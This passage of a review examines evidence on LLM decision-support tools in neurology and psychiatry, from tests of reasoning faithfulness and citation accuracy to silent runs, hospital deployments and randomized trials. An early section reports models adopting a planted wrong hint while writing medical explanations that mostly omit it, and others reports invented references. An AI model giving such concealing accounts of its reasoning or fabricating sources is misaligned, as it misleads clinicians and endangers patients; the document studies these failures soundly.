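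Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited exam questions and checked whether the models' answers and reasoning changed. In one example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 open models, 73% of edits to a patient's age or sex, a negation or a severity word left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so some of the edits may not have needed a mention. Accuracy also barely changed when the researchers corrupted the reasoning and had the model continue from there, which is stronger evidence that the answers depended little on the reasoning. These were small models answering exam questions, and a large model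 may depend more on its reasoning in a hard case.

The most convincing evidence comes from a test in which the researchers knew what had changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 exam questions and added a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time. Those from GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did, so a reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and nothing about the hint that caused it.

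A clinical equivalent might be a referral letter that says "known epileptic", or a doctor who types in their own suspicion. These would probably influence the model less than being told the correct option outright. But a doctor who mentions a suspicion should not count the model's agreement as a second opinion, even if it is well argued.

### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

A reader can check a cited source without knowing anything about the model, if the source exists. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for references on ten topics in neurological intensive care, with web search turned off. Of 300 references, 85 (28%) did not exist and 165 (55%) had at least one error. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. Three of the invented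 references had a working identifier. On prolonged seizures that persist despite anesthesia, a topic a doctor may well be searching in a hurry, 13 of 30 references were invented.

Retrieval-augmented generation tools should rarely invent a source, but the sources they cite may not support their answers. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that systems with linked sources produced no unverifiable claims, but the study they cite for this, which compared Neura with neurologists, had only five cases.

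*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and were told to back every claim with an exact quotation. A separate LLM, whose judgments the researchers checked against people's, decided whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The best models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims but fully supported only 37%.

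Nearly all the quotations outside that 37% supported part of the claim, such as the choice of drug but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85%. So Claude had mostly quoted too little, which developers can probably fix. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that training a model to cite faithfully cut the share of unsupported claims from 30% to 5%, as judged by physicians. The sample deliberately included many suspect claims, so neither figure is a typical rate.

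In a dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians judged whether each cited source supported the tool's answer before giving their own final answer. This check was useful because the tool was right 93% of the time when most raters found at least one supporting source, compared with 66% when they found none.

When a wrong answer came with a source that seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support the tool's answer. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have judged its sources generously. Still, a genuine and relevant passage may not apply to the patient, and a clinician can tell only from the patient's own details.

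### Whether stated confidence means anything

In neurology, models' confidence ratings have been a poor guide to whether their answers are correct. In the brain hemorrhage study, GPT-5.5's confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong, and ChatGPT-5's ratings on neurology board questions were no better. Ay and colleagues also ran 20 of their patients' cases through the model three times. Its risk estimates hardly changed (an agreement score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but its confidence in them varied much more (0.53).

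Clinicians can easily confuse the risk estimate and the confidence rating on a screen. A risk estimate such as "a 60% chance of this complication" is a prediction that a hospital can compare with its patients' outcomes, while "75% confident" is only the model's own rating of that prediction. A hospital that has stored and scored a few hundred answers could replace that rating with how often similar answers were right, which would be more useful.

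### One recommendation shown three ways

Suppose a tool reads the record of the 45-year-old woman with persistent depression and recommends venlafaxine, an antidepressant that can raise blood pressure. A psychiatrist might see one of three versions of the recommendation.

The bare version says "switch to venlafaxine". The second adds a fluent paragraph: two antidepressants have failed, venlafaxine works on an additional chemical messenger, and nothing in her history rules it out. The third has no argument. It quotes an (invented) guideline passage, which allows venlafaxine after two antidepressants, each taken at full dose for at least four weeks, if blood pressure is under control. Beside it are three entries from her chart:

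- sertraline 150 mg, January to April
- escitalopram 10 mg, started May 2, stopped May 9 because of nausea
- blood pressure 124/78, measured two years ago

| What is wrong | Bare | With fluent reasoning | With passage and chart entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took the second drug for only a week | Found only from memory or by opening the chart | The same, though "two have failed" is at least a claim to question | Visible from the dates |
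| Her blood pressure reading is out of date | Found only from memory or by opening the chart | Harder to suspect, because the text says nothing rules the drug out | Visible from the date |
| The guideline sets a condition she does not meet | Found only by someone who knows the guideline | The same | Visible, if the quotation includes the condition |
| An old letter that the tool never retrieved records a manic episode | Found only by asking her or reading further | The same | The same |

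The fluent version takes the longest to read and adds little that the psychiatrist can check. Some German trainees in general practice interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named fluent, plausible wording as a possible source of bias. The third version is short enough for a ten-minute consultation, but the entries should appear next to the recommendation, since a psychiatrist who already favors venlafaxine may never click to see them.

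No version mentions the manic episode. This is the most dangerous omission because an antidepressant can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder. The tool could help by listing which records it searched, for example "notes since 2021; no mention of mania found". The psychiatrist would then know that the tool had not searched the older letters, though it would still be wise to ask the patient about past mania.

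### Whether a tool with proven benefits must explain itself

Some people argue that none of this matters if a tool demonstrably improves patients' health. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it prevents relapses, although researchers still debate how it works. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgments either. One clinician in the heart-tracing interviews described relying on "a bit of instinct and gut". Explanations could also do harm if they encouraged clinicians to overrule a tool that is right more often than they are, as the dermatology tool was.

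The comparison with drugs is weakened by the fact that every lithium tablet of a given strength is meant to be the same, whereas a model writes a new answer for each patient and its maker may change it without notice. A trial also measures average benefit, so a psychiatrist can't use it to tell whether a particular recommendation is bad. Lithium trials have the same limitation, but doctors can prescribe the drug without knowing its mechanism because they measure its level in the blood and test the kidneys to notice when treatment is going wrong.

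How much explanation a clinician needs probably depends on what other ways there are to catch a mistake. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanation is critical in poorer countries because doctors there often lack tests to confirm a diagnosis. Psychiatrists lack such tests everywhere, so the argument applies to them in rich countries too.

So the drug argument succeeds against a demand to know how the model computes, and largely against a demand for stated reasoning. It is a much weaker reason to hide the guideline passage and the chart entries, which are easy to display and let a clinician independently review the basis of the advice, as some regulators expect. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.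 A psychiatric version should include some wrong recommendations and a group that sees the chart entries.

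## Studies of tools in use in clinics and hospitals

In the experiments described so far, clinicians had set aside time to look at a tool's advice. In a working hospital, they may be too busy to open the tool or have to decide before it has the data it needs. A hospital can look for such problems in two steps before a randomized trial. The first is a silent run, a prospective offline test in which the tool processes new patients' data inside the hospital's own systems as the data arrive. The second is to let a few clinicians use the tool on real patients under close supervision.

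### Silent runs

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart drug research, recommends using a silent run to check calibration and to look for missing data, slow answers and patients outside the tool's intended use. In a first-seizure clinic, for example, a witness's account of the attack might arrive as a scanned letter that the tool can't read, a problem that a test on typed records would not reveal.

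*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent run that uncovered a serious fault in a tool that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that needs surgery. The tool, which is not an LLM, had an AUC of 0.90 on old images. In the silent run, it flagged all 523 kidneys as blocked, and its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

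The team first suspected the mix of patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause of the low AUC was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The team had found this fix using the same patients, so it had to test the fix on new ones. In a second silent run, the retrained tool reached an AUC of 0.91, although it correctly identified only 54% of the kidneys without a blockage. LLMs are probably less affected by a change of format than this model was, but an export that cuts off long notes would harm any tool's performance.

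Many silent trials assess much less than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUC and similar measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients in the clinic. Kwong's team could see from the AUC that something was wrong, but they had to examine the patients and the files to find out what.

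No formal guidelines exist for silent runs, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The group Project CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants hospitals to be required to do a silent run before they adopt a tool. That seems reasonable for tools that read the record automatically, but it would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which has nothing to read until a doctor decides what to type.

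Silent runs also raise an ethical problem in psychiatry. If the tool flags a patient as likely to attempt suicide, the researchers have to choose between keeping quiet and warning the clinic. A warning may save a life, but it also changes the outcome the tool was predicting. The researchers should decide how to handle such cases before the run starts, for example by having an independent psychiatrist review the most alarming ones, and report how often that psychiatrist stepped in.

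### Supervised use by a few clinicians

The main guideline for early live studies is DECIDE-AI, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped develop. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) compares such studies to the early phases of drug testing, which look mainly at safety before a large trial measures benefit. Its 27-item checklist covers small-scale usefulness, safety, how people work with the tool, and preparation for a larger trial.

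DECIDE-AI treats clinicians as study participants, alongside patients. A tool may work well for a neurologist who has used it for a month and badly for a locum on their first day, so a study should report who the users were and how their performance changed with practice. Developers may also change the tool during the study, provided they do so safely and report it, whereas in a randomized trial such changes would make the result hard to interpret.

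The guideline makes a comparison group optional. Vasey and colleagues argue that small studies usually have too few patients and clinicians to measure a benefit, and that their main purpose is to find problems. The guideline does not cover clinicians' trust in the tool or the interpretability of its output, because researchers have no accepted way to measure either.

### SHAKED in an emergency department

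SHAKED, a decision-support tool that combines several LLMs, runs in the emergency department of Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa. Its developer, Shahar Shelly, heads the hospital's neurology department. In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a four-week DECIDE-AI study of SHAKED with 1,138 emergency patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. The results below come from a summary by Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

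| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that experts rated clinically appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Use by physicians, start to end of study | 68% to 30% |
| Average length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
| Difference in time taken by consultations | 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool (P = 0.077) |

The safety results are encouraging but limited. With one inappropriate answer in a sample of 100, the true rate could be about 5%. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool, the true rate of adverse events could be as high as about 1 in 190 patients, even though there were none in the study. The rate could be higher among patients whose physician opened the tool.

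Yesil attributes the fall in use to fatigue, because each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open SHAKED by 28%. At that rate, if half of the physicians opened it at the start of a shift, only about 21% would do so four hours later. But fatigue during a shift doesn't explain why use fell over four weeks, unless shifts also became longer. Physicians may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, or found that the tool rarely told them anything new.

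Physicians may also have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that physicians were selective. If so, a fall in use is less worrying, because a tool can be useful even if physicians open it only for a few difficult decisions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record why physicians did not open the tool.

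Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that, after six months of use, SHAKED had shortened admission by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The study's P value implies a confidence interval for the change in consultation waits from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer, so a 25-minute reduction during the study's four weeks would be surprising. The two figures may cover different periods and measure slightly different things, and the tool may have improved. The study's result still deserves more weight because it had a parallel unit for comparison.

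Shelly has also described a case that looked like a stroke, in which SHAKED identified inflamed gums, according to Hadar's Hebrew report for Ynet, *From Apparent Stroke to Suspected Abuse* (2026). A neurologist would want a tool to catch such mistakes, but to judge how valuable this is, a hospital would also have to count the real strokes for which the tool suggested something harmless.

### An assistant that kept its users

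*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant that a European university hospital installed in its electronic health record system. The hospital tested it for a month with 28 physicians, 64% of whom used it daily, and then offered it to everyone. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly.

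Yuksel fairly describes this as sustained use, but it was much lighter than in the pilot. The 28 pilot physicians averaged 17 conversations each in one month, while the later users averaged between 14 and 15 each over five months, or about three a month. Some of the later users probably joined late, which lowers the average, and pilots tend to attract enthusiasts. A hospital that budgets from a pilot could therefore greatly overestimate later use.

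In the pilot, people used the assistant mainly to summarize records, find information and draft notes, tasks that made up over 70% of conversations. Help with these tasks saves work that clinicians have to do anyway, whereas diagnostic advice gives them more to read. This may be why the assistant retained users better than SHAKED, although the hospitals and the measures of use differ too much for a firm conclusion.

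Voluntary feedback also fell after the pilot. A hospital can't assume that a tool works well just because complaints have stopped, and Yuksel recommends adding automatic monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found few direct accounts of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

### Whether the advice reached anyone

Both 2026 reviews list prospective studies, but hardly any involved advice to a treating clinician. The table shows the six neurology studies as Gorenshtein and colleagues describe them.

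| What the model did | Sample size | Use by the treating clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed seizures and epilepsy | 37 | None described |
| Recommended treatment for prolonged seizures | Not reported | None described |
| Answered patients' questions about migraine | 30 | None described |
| Judged from speech whether Parkinson's medication was working | 66 | None described |
| Recommended for or against radiotherapy for brain tumors | 101 | None described |
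| Drafted reports on nerve and muscle tests | 200 | Physicians revised the drafts |

Only the last of these, the Haifa trial in which AI drafts did not improve physicians' EMG reports, shows what clinicians did with the output. Two of the others point to problems that live use could make worse. In the study of prolonged seizures, the models followed guidelines more closely when the prompt was more detailed. A doctor treating a prolonged seizure is unlikely to write a detailed prompt, so the hospital would have to build one into the tool. In the brain tumor study, GPT-4 matched most of the doctors' decisions but tended to recommend radiotherapy when the case for it was unclear. The study doesn't show whether doctors would correct this or follow it.

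Gorenshtein and colleagues also state that all six studies used systems with enhancements such as retrieval or several cooperating agents, and suggest that plain prompting may not be good enough for clinical use. That may be right, but these studies don't support it, because the paper's table lists retrieval only for the EMG trial and names ordinary models for the other five.

Leung and colleagues list seven prospective studies in mental health but do not describe any in which a tool advised a clinician about a current patient. Four concerned patient support or therapy training, and a fifth was a simulated training exercise. The other two are closer to clinical work. In one, a GPT-based conversation screened people for depression, and the results agreed well with clinical diagnoses, but the sample was very small. In the other, an LLM rated the mood of short written answers, and the ratings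 predicted whether depression would soon get worse. A clinic might use such ratings to decide whom to call first, but researchers would still have to test whether those calls help.

### Fitting a tool into the visit

The history a neurologist or psychiatrist takes is often long, and someone has to enter it into the tool. Typing 800 words at 40 words a minute takes 20 minutes. Few clinicians have that much time, so they will type a summary of mostly what they already consider important. Kwong and colleagues recommend timing this step during the silent run. Their own users needed less than a minute, but they only had to upload images.

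Tools built into the health record remove the need for typing. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*, reports the launch of one such product in November. The usefulness of these tools still depends on which data they analyze. The registry entry for an LLM study in Rambam's emergency department, which Syfrah reproduces, describes a system that analyzes structured data, such as test results and coded diagnoses, but a witness's description of a seizure rarely fits into a coded field.

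A tool that reads only the finished note also gives its advice late. If the neurologist writes the note after the man who collapsed has gone home, the neurologist has to phone him to act on a reminder to ask whether he felt light-headed. A tool that listens to the interview could give the reminder while he is still in the room, but the clinic would need his consent to record him, and a psychiatric patient may say less when a microphone is on. A simpler compromise is to run the tool on the referral letter before the visit, so that the clinician starts with a list of questions.

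In acute stroke, a tool's advice has to arrive within minutes, because clot-dissolving treatment works less well the longer it is delayed. Suppose a tool gives the right advice for 90 of 100 patients, but its answer arrives before the team decides for only 60 of the 100. If its early and late answers are equally accurate, it can help with at most 54 decisions. A silent run, in which clinicians don't see the tool's answers, can measure how often they arrive in time if the hospital records the time of each answer and each decision.

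A narrower task may suit these minutes better. Gorenshtein and colleagues list a tool that could search a patient's notes, during the scan, for reasons not to give the clot-dissolving drug. It was about 99% accurate on 150 synthetic notes, but it sometimes flagged an old problem as a current one. Such an error could lead the team to withhold the treatment or to lose time checking.

Even an accurate alert about suicide risk can protect a patient only if someone responds to it. If a hospital checks the notes of 5,000 outpatients every night and the tool flags 1% of them, staff have 50 alerts to answer each day. At 15 minutes of a nurse's time per alert, that is 12.5 hours of work. The hospital has to decide who does this work, how quickly, and who takes over at weekends. A silent run shows in advance how many alerts to expect, but only live use shows whether staff still answer them after a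 month.

Shelly has warned that doctors could lose the ability to think without help, and suggests leaving them one step of the decision to complete alone, according to Shahaf's Hebrew report for Ynet, *People Make More Mistakes* (2026). This might protect their skills, but it would also add work to a tool that tired physicians already tend not to open, so the hospital should test how it affects both use and skill.

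### Where psychiatric notes go

Psychiatric notes can include accounts of abuse, crimes, drug use and other people's secrets. When a tool runs on an outside company's servers, this material leaves the hospital, which may lead some patients to avoid care. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that soldiers are less likely to seek treatment if they think their commanders might see their data.

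Doctors may still put patient notes into outside AI tools after a hospital bans them. When Israel's Health Ministry restricted these tools on hospital computers, doctors switched to using them on personal devices, according to physicians and AI experts quoted in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026). A hospital has even less control over a note that a psychiatrist pastes into a chatbot on their own phone. A ban is therefore more likely to work if the hospital offers a reasonable alternative.

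Bandara and colleagues propose running the whole tool on a phone or tablet. Their app combines three small open models, which they trained further on conversations between psychiatrists and patients and then compressed. The app compares the models' diagnoses and reports a consensus. Because everything runs on the device, no patient data leave it and the app works without a network connection.

This protection uses much of a phone's memory and makes responses slow. Bandara and colleagues estimate that a compressed model with three billion parameters needs 1.5 to 2 GB of memory. Three of them would need 4.5 to 6 GB, and many phones have only 6 to 12 GB in total. Small models on phones produce about 5 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A 200-word explanation, or roughly 270 tokens, would take 18 to 54 seconds, and three in a row would take up to almost three minutes, plus extra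 time to read a long history.

The models are also far smaller than those that have done best in tests of psychiatric diagnosis. Bandara and colleagues report that the app's accuracy is comparable to that of their earlier server-based system, but that does not show how the app compares with a leading model or a psychiatrist. If nothing leaves the phone, the hospital can't collect the app's answers to look for mistakes, so it would need another way to check the app, such as regular tests on invented cases.

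The assistant that Yuksel describes runs on the hospital's own servers, which is a middle course. Its model has 235 billion parameters and would take up well over 100 GB even when compressed, so the hospital needs expensive hardware and staff to maintain it. For most psychiatric services, this is probably better than running a model on a phone, because it allows a much stronger model and central monitoring. A phone makes more sense in a remote clinic or a military deployment, where the network is unreliable or patients distrust the institution that runs the servers.

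### What observation cannot show

Live studies without a proper control group are good at finding practical problems but poor at measuring benefit. Comparing patients whose doctors opened the tool with patients whose doctors did not can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Suppose the tool has no effect on length of stay, but patients who arrive early in a shift stay four hours and those who arrive late stay six. If equal numbers arrive early and late, and doctors open the tool for 80% of the early patients and 20% of the late ones, the average stay is 4.4 hours with the tool and 5.6 hours without it, a difference of 1.2 hours due entirely to when the patients arrived.

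Comparing a department with itself a year earlier has similar problems, because staffing, beds and the season also affect waiting times. Comparing it with a parallel unit, as in the SHAKED study, avoids most of these problems. But the two units may still differ in their patients and doctors, and doctors who move between them may apply what they learned from the tool in the unit without it.

Live use also makes accuracy harder to measure. If a neurologist accepts a tool's wrong diagnosis of epilepsy, that diagnosis goes into the record, and a later comparison with the record will count the tool as right. To catch such errors, researchers must either have the cases reviewed by someone who has not seen the tool's answer or follow the patients until the mistake becomes clear.

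To measure a tool's effect on patients, researchers have to randomly choose which clinicians get it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues did this at 16 facilities in Kenya for *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

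## Randomized trials that measure patients' health

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues took place in general primary care. Researchers do not yet seem to have finished a similar trial in neurology or psychiatry, in which they randomly gave some clinicians an LLM decision-support tool and compared their patients' health with that of other clinicians' patients.

Some neurology studies have come close to being randomized trials that measure patients' health. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Diagnosis of Neurologic Cases With Large Language Models* lists a completed randomized trial among physicians with at least two years of neurology training, and Syfrah gives its target as 40 participants. The trial measured how well the physicians diagnosed cases, not how patients fared. In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Application of large language models in emergency neurology*, an LLM diagnoses 433 real patients,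 but there is no comparison group. Researchers have also published plans for randomized trials of LLMs that patients use themselves. For example, *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial evaluating the artificial intelligence health education* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an LLM that teaches people about their stroke.

Two registered stroke trials may come closer, although neither registry entry specifies an LLM. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Construction and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision System for Reperfusion Therapy* describes LingBao, a system that works out how long ago a stroke began, checks for reasons not to treat, and recommends for or against dissolving or removing the clot. Zhejiang University plans to randomize 20 Chinese stroke centers, with about 3,000 patients, and to measure disability after 90 days. Enrollment had not begun. The second trial, described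 in Tundra Space's *Artificial Intelligence Support for Stroke*, is due to include 516 patients at one hospital between September 2026 and March 2027. Its main outcome is whether more patients get clot-dissolving treatment. This is a risky measure of success because a tool could raise the number by recommending treatment to patients it will harm. The trial will also measure safety and clinical results, but 516 patients may be too few to detect a rise in brain hemorrhages.

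### Depression tools that are not LLMs

The closest completed trial in psychiatry tested Aifred, which uses a conventional deep-learning model rather than a large language model. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues randomized 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States. Clinicians with the tool saw their patients' questionnaire scores, step-by-step advice from a treatment guideline, and the estimated chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations. The other clinicians received the same questionnaire scores and guideline training, so the tool was compared with rather good care.

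Neither the patients nor the raters who interviewed them about their symptoms knew which group the patients were in. The clinicians knew whether they had the tool, but the researchers did not tell them what the trial would measure. After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) in the tool group were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group (P = 0.01).

This promising result depends on very few patients. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that about 10% of similar patients recover in other studies, which would be two of the 19. If two had recovered, the same statistical test would have given a P value of about 0.19. The test also treated the patients as independent, although some shared a clinician. That probably matters less, because clinicians who recruited patients averaged fewer than three each.

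The uneven group sizes are a bigger worry. Clinicians with the tool recruited 53 patients, and those without it recruited 21. The clinicians knew their group when they decided whom to invite, so the two sets of patients may have differed in ways the trial did not record. Clinicians who were keen to use the tool may also have tried harder in general. The trial stopped early because it ran out of money, and many of its authors worked for or owned shares in the tool's maker.

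Even if the benefit is real, the AI may not have caused it. About two-thirds of clinicians looked at its predictions at the first visit, and the predictions tended to favor one drug, escitalopram. The guideline advice, which clinicians could consult at every visit, may have contributed more to the benefit.

A second trial, PETRUSHKA, tested a tool that helps choose an antidepressant using a prediction model and the patient's preferences. By eight weeks, 17% of patients in the tool group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care, according to ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026). The tool group also had milder symptoms of depression and anxiety at 24 weeks, though a lot of data were missing and the trial was not double-blind.

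Patients who help choose a drug may tolerate its side effects for longer, whether or not the tool's prediction was accurate. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, said in ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant continuation* that his team is designing a double-blind study to separate the effect of patient involvement from that of the prediction. The benefit also seemed larger in primary care, according to ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA tool improves antidepressant persistence*, so psychiatric clinics may not do as well.

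### A stroke tool in 77 hospitals

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a much larger trial in neurology, also tested a tool that its investigators do not describe as an LLM. The tool analyzes brain scans, classifies the cause of the stroke and recommends guideline-based treatment. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports that 38 Chinese hospitals used the tool and 39 gave usual care, with 21,603 patients in all.

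| | With the tool | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| The same within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |

At three months, that is about one fewer event for every 95 patients. Bleeding did not increase. Neither disability nor deaths from all causes differed significantly, which a physician commenting on the abstract found slightly odd. One avoided event per 95 patients may be too few to change the overall figures for disability, since most disability comes from the first stroke.

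It is less clear how the tool achieved such a large effect. The published counts work out at about eight care measures per patient, so a rise of 1.6 percentage points means roughly 12 extra items of recommended care per 100 patients. Preventing one event with every 12 items would be a surprisingly large effect. The tool may have improved something the score doesn't include, such as matching the treatment to the cause of the stroke. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* notes that the hospitals may also have differed in other ways, including in later outpatient care. The trial was open-label, so staff knew which hospitals had the tool.

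### An LLM in Kenyan primary care

The Kenyan trial tested the most similar technology. Its tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o inside the health record system of Penda Health, a private network of clinics. It checked what the clinician typed and returned a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave the tool to 52 of them and not to the other 51, then enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks.

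Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This reversal can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter at two clinics, from 4% to 3% at one and from 1% to 0.75% at the other. If the first clinic sees 60% of the tool group and 30% of the control group, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the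 tool and 1.9% without it.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was optimistic for a tool that mostly comments on ordinary consultations.

The notes improved with the tool: when a panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the group that used it. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. About 13% of the patients had a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis, but the planned subgroup analyses did not include them as a separate group. The trial also excluded people who could not consent because of impaired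 mental capacity, which would rule out many of the patients who most concern neurologists and psychiatrists.

### How fewer errors can leave patients no better off

An earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), looks much more positive. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Physicians who read the notes of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the tool group. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

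Penda also assigned clinicians at random in the earlier study, and its results do not contradict the trial's. Both found better notes and no clear gain in health. When staff in the earlier study phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

Most patients in primary care get better even when the clinician makes a mistake. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply about 345 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits without the tool and 290 with it. If an error doubled the risk of treatment failure from 1.5% to 3%, avoiding those 55 errors would prevent about 0.8 failures per 1,000 patients (55 × 1.5%), lowering the failure rate from about 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need more than 400,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably.

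Clinicians may also have followed the tool's advice at different rates in the two studies. In the earlier study, Penda coached clinicians to act on the tool's alerts and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The trial added no such incentives. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

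Better notes might also make care look more improved than it is. Reviewers can judge only what the clinician wrote down, and the largest fall in the earlier study, 32%, was in errors of history-taking and examination. That fall probably came partly from clinicians asking better questions and partly from their writing better notes.

A Nigerian study examined this problem by having two sets of doctors judge the same care plans. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers at two clinics wrote a plan for each patient, read an LLM's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions without being told which was which. Because the LLM's advice did not affect the patients' care, the study could not show whether it improved their health.

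The health workers said the LLM helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer drugs but included more useless tests.

Academic doctors who read only the notes were more impressed. They reviewed notes for 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions.

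| Who judged the 59 patients' plans | Original plans with an error | Revised plans with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 63% | 48% |
| Physicians who had seen the patients | 93% | 90% |

The academic doctors may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned uncontrolled high blood pressure, which does most of its damage years later. Fifty-nine hand-picked patients are too few to establish that the two groups of doctors differed. But psychiatric notes leave out at least as much as the notes in this study, so a psychiatric study that relies on reviewers reading notes could easily overrate a tool.

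### Why researchers randomize clinicians

Drug trials usually randomize individual patients. If a trial of a decision-support tool did the same, a clinician could have the tool for one patient and not for the next, and what they learned from the first could change how they treated the second. In the earlier Kenyan study, the share of tool-group visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning what caused the alerts. If the same clinicians had also treated the control patients, those patients would have benefited too, and the tool would have looked less useful than it was.

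A cluster-randomized trial avoids this by assigning each clinician or hospital to one group throughout. However, it has fewer units to randomize, so the groups are more likely to differ by chance. This resulted in the uneven spread across the Kenyan clinics and the uneven recruitment in AID-ME. Researchers can prevent uneven recruitment by enrolling every eligible patient, or by having someone who does not know the clinician's group invite patients, as the Kenyan research assistants apparently did.

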